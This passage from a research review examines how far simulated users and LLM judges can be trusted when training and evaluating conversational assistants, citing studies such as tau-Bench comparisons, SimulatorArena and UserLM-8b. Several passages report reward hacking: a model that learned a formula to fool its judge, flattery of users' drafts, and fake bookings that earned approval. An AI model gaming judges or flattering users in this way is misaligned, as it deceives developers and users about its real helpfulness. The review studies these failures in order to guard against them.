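Such a limit requires a reliable score for accuracy or helpfulness, which ambiguous tasks often lack. Without one, the usefulness of approval depends on what the user can judge. Someone giving a wedding speech can judge well whether it sounds like them, so their rating contains information about a goal that nobody wrote down. The simulated customers who gave a thumbs-up for a booking that didn't exist couldn't judge whether it was real. Approval is therefore better evidence about taste and unstated goals than about facts, although an assistant could still raise its rating by praising the user's own draft.

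Developers can also limit how much user approval influences release decisions. OpenAI had an independent warning from its expert testers but gave more weight to users' favourable reactions. Han and colleagues built a predictor of how many hearts a new model would receive, and its forecasts had a 0.95 correlation with the actual results across ten models that Meta had not trained directly on hearts. They still recommend using it only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety, because by itself it mainly measures a positive tone.

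## How far simulated users and LLM judges can be trusted

Han and colleagues could compare their predictions with the hearts that real users left. CollabLLM, PPP and CIGAsk relied mostly on a language model to play the user, and CollabLLM and PPP also used a model to score the conversation. If the simulated user is easier to help than real users are, or the judge scores more generously than they would, an assistant can earn a high reward for behaviour that people don't want. Several teams have recently given people and models the same tasks to measure how much they differ.

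### Simulated customers and real ones

The largest of these comparisons is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), by several of the researchers who developed PPP. They recruited 451 people to play the customers in τ-Bench, the simulated shop and airline where Deng and colleagues tested their clarifier. The participants and 31 language models worked from the same 165 written tasks and talked to the same agent, GPT-5.2. The table compares people with one of the models, using approximate counts from word lists and text patterns.

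| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Uncertain | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also supplied more information at once than people did. A person might ask for help with a return and give a first name, while a simulator would add the surname, email address, order number and date. Simulators were also less likely to complain when the agent made a mistake and more likely to politely try something else.

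Such customers make the agent's job easier. It completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, and it did better with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. Even 63.6% may be too high for ordinary customers, because the participants were following a script and had no real problem, such as a missed flight, to worry about.

The result also depends on which model plays the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the simulator. The agent's success rate on τ-Bench's 115 shop tasks was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer who switched simulators between two tests could mistake that difference for progress.

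Seshadri and colleagues then chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, for people in four countries to try. Because of how they chose the tasks, the agent's average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. With people in the United States the average was 45.2%, but the differences were larger at some levels of difficulty. On tasks where the agent succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. On tasks where it always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so chance in the selection probably explains part of the gap on these hardest tasks, but it doesn't explain the gap on the easier ones.

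The simulator's errors were also larger for some groups than for others. Among US participants, its average error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with the first group and 39.4% with the second. A developer who used only simulated customers wouldn't notice that the agent served the second group worse, and training with them would give the agent little practice at serving that group better.

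### Whether rankings of assistants carry over

Simulated users can be too easy to help and still lead to a correct ranking of assistants, which may be enough for choosing between them. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine assistants on mathematics problems or documents. Simulated users then attempted the same tasks, GPT-4o rated the assistants, and the researchers compared its ratings with people's ratings.

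With a basic simulator, the correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Adding a profile of the user, which could describe how they wrote, what they already understood and what they liked in a document, raised these to 0.77 and 0.70. The profile also made the messages more realistic. In tutoring, the basic simulator wrote about 90 words per message, compared with 24 for the simulator with a profile and 16 for people. A simulated tutoring conversation cost 9 cents, and a real one cost $5.33.

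These correlations are good enough for a first selection. However, the profiles came from the same conversations that the simulators had to reproduce, so they may partly reflect how well the assistant did. For example, a note that a student often pushes back could reflect the student's temperament or poor tutoring.

The document simulator also barely distinguished between most assistants. When Dou and colleagues used it to test 18 assistants, 17 had average interaction ratings between 8.82 and 9.10 out of 10. People had also rated most assistants similarly on documents, so the narrow range may be accurate, but it gives a developer little reason to choose one over another. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents with simulators first, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to check whether the ranking stays the same.

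### Users who have not formed a goal

In all these studies, the people had a task to complete or had at least planned a document before they started. A simulator given a complete, precise goal can't represent someone who has no such goal, however natural its messages sound. If the assistant asks what tone the user wants, a simulator with a finished document in its prompt, like CollabLLM's, can answer from it, so the question looks useful. A real user may not know the answer until they read a draft that feels wrong. Training with such a simulator therefore rewards an assistant for getting information out of users, not for helping them work out what they want.

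A less detailed prompt improves a simulated user's wording but doesn't specify how the user's goal develops. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that simulators given every detail in their prompts simply repeated them, so the team gave them short summaries of what the user was trying to do instead.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, built a simulator that partly does. It stores the goal as a tree that runs from broad wishes to specific ones, such as from an animal to a pet to a cat. At first, the simulated user can only ask for a poem with an animal in it. If the assistant writes about a pet, or asks whether the animal should be one, the user can ask for a pet from then on. An open question such as "What kind of animal?" gets a vague reply. Options that nearly match also help a little, since people often find out what they want by seeing what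 they don't. The reward for each reply is

*r* = number of newly discovered wishes − min(*λ* × tokens above a limit, 1)

CollabLLM did worse than the new models in these simulations because it mostly asked clarifying questions that the users couldn't answer. Kim and colleagues also tested their method with 75 people and report higher satisfaction and shorter completion times. This suggests that showing people options can work better than asking them to specify what they want.

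The reward can favor long menus over short drafts, though. Each discovery earns a full point and the penalty for length never exceeds 1, so a long menu that uncovers three wishes earns at least 2 points, while a short draft that uncovers one earns at most 1. The tree also comes from a finished story, article or drawing, so the final goal existed before the conversation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users never abandon a wish and can discover only preferences they were already disposed to have. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) also works backwards, starting with a question that has a known answer and building a conversation that ends with that question. Neither simulator covers a person who would have been happy with any of several results and settles on the one the assistant showed first.

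### How well judges agree with people

Dou and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the real conversations. Its ratings of the interaction correlated with people's at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for documents. These are correlations between averages for 27 groups of about 17 conversations each, and averaging hides mistakes about individual conversations. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the users' own quirks, a correlation of 0.85 between such averages can occur even when the correlation across individual conversations is only about 0.25.

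Accurate average scores are enough to rank assistants, but GRPO compares a few replies to the same request, so errors in individual scores matter. Random errors partly cancel out over many updates, but systematic errors don't. Zhou and colleagues found several systematic errors when GPT-5.1 filled in the same survey as their participants. It rated the agent as more human-like than people did by 55% of the scale, and gave an overall score that was too high by 18%. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the task had succeeded. If a judge overrated every conversation equally, GRPO would subtract the excess along with the group average. But if a judge rates nearly every reply as natural, its scores differ too little to train a model to sound less robotic.

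No judge could agree with everyone. When two people worked with the same assistant on the same document topic, their ratings differed in 78.5% of cases and were more than a point apart in 41.9%.

Length and style can also sway a judge. In a 2023 test for MT-Bench, an early benchmark that used LLM judges, researchers padded answers with reworded copies of items already in them. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded version about 91% of the time, and GPT-4 about 9%. Stronger judges resist such crude padding, but correcting for length in general is harder because people sometimes want more detail. Participants in the study by Suh and colleagues sometimes praised thorough, well-organised replies and sometimes preferred shorter ones. Models may also favour their own writing, although Dou and colleagues found no sign of this in five judges.

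Even a program that checks the result can disagree with users. τ-Bench compares the shop's or airline's database with the correct final state. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some τ-Bench tasks have known faults, but the disagreement doesn't prove the check wrong, because customers can't see the database. Williams and colleagues' simulated users similarly couldn't see that their bookings had failed.

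### Training against a judge for many steps

A judge that does well on a fixed set of replies may do badly once a model trains against it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as a stand-in for people's preferences. Smaller judges were trained to imitate its scores, and each judge then supplied the reward for training another model for up to 1,200 steps. Some judges gave a score at once, while others reasoned in writing first.

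Judges that scored immediately and judges that reasoned first agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally well on fixed replies. But when a judge that scored immediately was used in training, the model's reward kept rising while its score from gpt-oss-120b began to fall. With a judge that reasoned first, both scores rose.

Every rater in this experiment was a model, and the result looked like a success until the researchers read what the trained model was writing. It had learned a formula that misled gpt-oss-120b, even though the judging instructions included a rule against text designed to win high scores. The formula also worked on GPT-4.1. In a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, a model with 8 billion parameters won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above much stronger models. Using a different judge for the final test is a sensible precaution, but it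 can fail when the judges share a weakness.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that, on questions with definite answers, the share of wrong answers a judge accepted fell from 71.9% to 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. A judge can't do the same for a wedding speech because there is no correct speech to work out. Another remedy is to keep retraining the judge on the model's latest output, so that its training data includes new tricks as they appear. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes this approach for agents that operate websites, but still lists keeping judges reliable during long training as an open problem.

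### Simulators trained on real conversations

Developers can make simulated users more realistic by training them on what real users wrote. Naous and colleagues trained a model, UserLM-8b, to write the users' side of 343,951 conversations between people and ChatGPT. Ordinary assistants are bad at this role. In tests where the simulated user had asked a quiz question and the assistant said it didn't know, GPT-4o tried to answer its own question about 61% of the time, compared with 6% for UserLM-8b. When the assistant instead suggested a different topic, GPT-4o dropped its original question about 29% of the time, compared with 5% for UserLM-8b.

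GPT-4o solved 74.6% of a set of mathematics and programming tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. The lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate, because UserLM-8b often added demands to the original tasks, such as a ban on certain built-in functions, and the experiment included no live users for comparison. In Zhou and colleagues' study, UserLM-8b resembled people less than GPT-4o did, scoring 62.0 out of 100 to GPT-4o's 71.2. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent instead of the customer. UserLM-8b was trained on open-ended chats, which may have prepared it poorly for τ-Bench's detailed scripts.

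Suh and colleagues provide the best evidence for this remedy because they tested the resulting assistants with people. They trained the same small assistant with different simulators and kept the judges the same. One simulator was a model prompted to play a user, and another was fine-tuned on real users' messages. The first three rows of the table give the judges' scores out of 100, and the last row gives how often people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one.

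| Tested with | Untrained | Trained with prompted user | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted user | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| User fine-tuned on other conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
| People | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

Training with the prompted simulated user raised the assistant's score by 20 points when tested with that user and by 12 with the fine-tuned one, but people saw no overall improvement. Testing with a second simulator therefore revealed only part of the overestimate. Both scores came from the judges used in training, so part of the remaining 12-point gain may reflect biases specific to those judges.

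Three other judges compared the assistants on requests from real users. They preferred the assistant trained with the prompted user to the untrained one 55.4% of the time, and the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to the untrained one 68.4% of the time. Both rates are higher than people's, although the people worked on different tasks. The choice of simulator mattered most for open-ended work. In creative writing, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user met 12.9 percentage points more of the checklist items than the one trained with the prompted user. In mathematics and coding, the two did not differ significantly.

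### Varied partners and combined rewards

An easier remedy is to vary the prompted users. Suh and colleagues gave them real opening messages and different personality traits, such as impatience, which raised the assistant's win rate with the three judges from 55.4% to 61.3%. They didn't test that assistant with people. Describing realistic behaviour in the prompt doesn't reliably help either. When Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks, the simulator's similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

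In *CollabBench* (2026), the assistant plays one of two cooperative games, fetching household objects or cooking meals, with a simulated partner who may be anxious and talkative or avoid communication altogether. The reward combines the game's result with an affective reward of up to three points per step: one for a valid output, one for sending a message and up to one from an LLM judge for qualities such as helpfulness and empathy.

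After training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved by an average of 19.5% on efficiency and 24.4% on the affective measures. The affective average includes a 63% increase in one helpfulness score, but that score rose only from 0.45 to 0.74, compared with 1.63 for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek-V3.1 both played the partner and rated the collaboration, and the paper acknowledges that such ratings still need to be checked against human ratings.

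The most useful result is from a small study where 15 people played with three versions of the model. Both trained versions finished in fewer steps than the untrained one. Participants rated the version with the affective reward higher for helpfulness, trust and empathy, and called the version trained only on results efficient but cold. This comparison, which CollabLLM's and PPP's studies with people didn't include, supports adding an interaction reward to a reliable measure of success, at least for a pleasant game. But no version was trained on the affective reward alone. Participants didn't try a version trained without varied partners either, so the study can't show whether the variety helped.

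### Learning directly from real conversations

Developers could avoid simulators by training on records of real conversations. The main difficulty, as the blog post *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* explains, is that a record shows how a user reacted to the reply they received, but not how they would have reacted to a different one. If the assistant wrote an essay about a user's grandmother without asking anything, the record can't show how the user would have answered "Will someone read this aloud?"

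For future work, Suh and colleagues suggest starting training from part of a real conversation and simulating only a few more turns. The opening would then come from a person, and the simulator would have less time to drift from realistic behaviour. But a model would still generate the user's reaction to the new reply.
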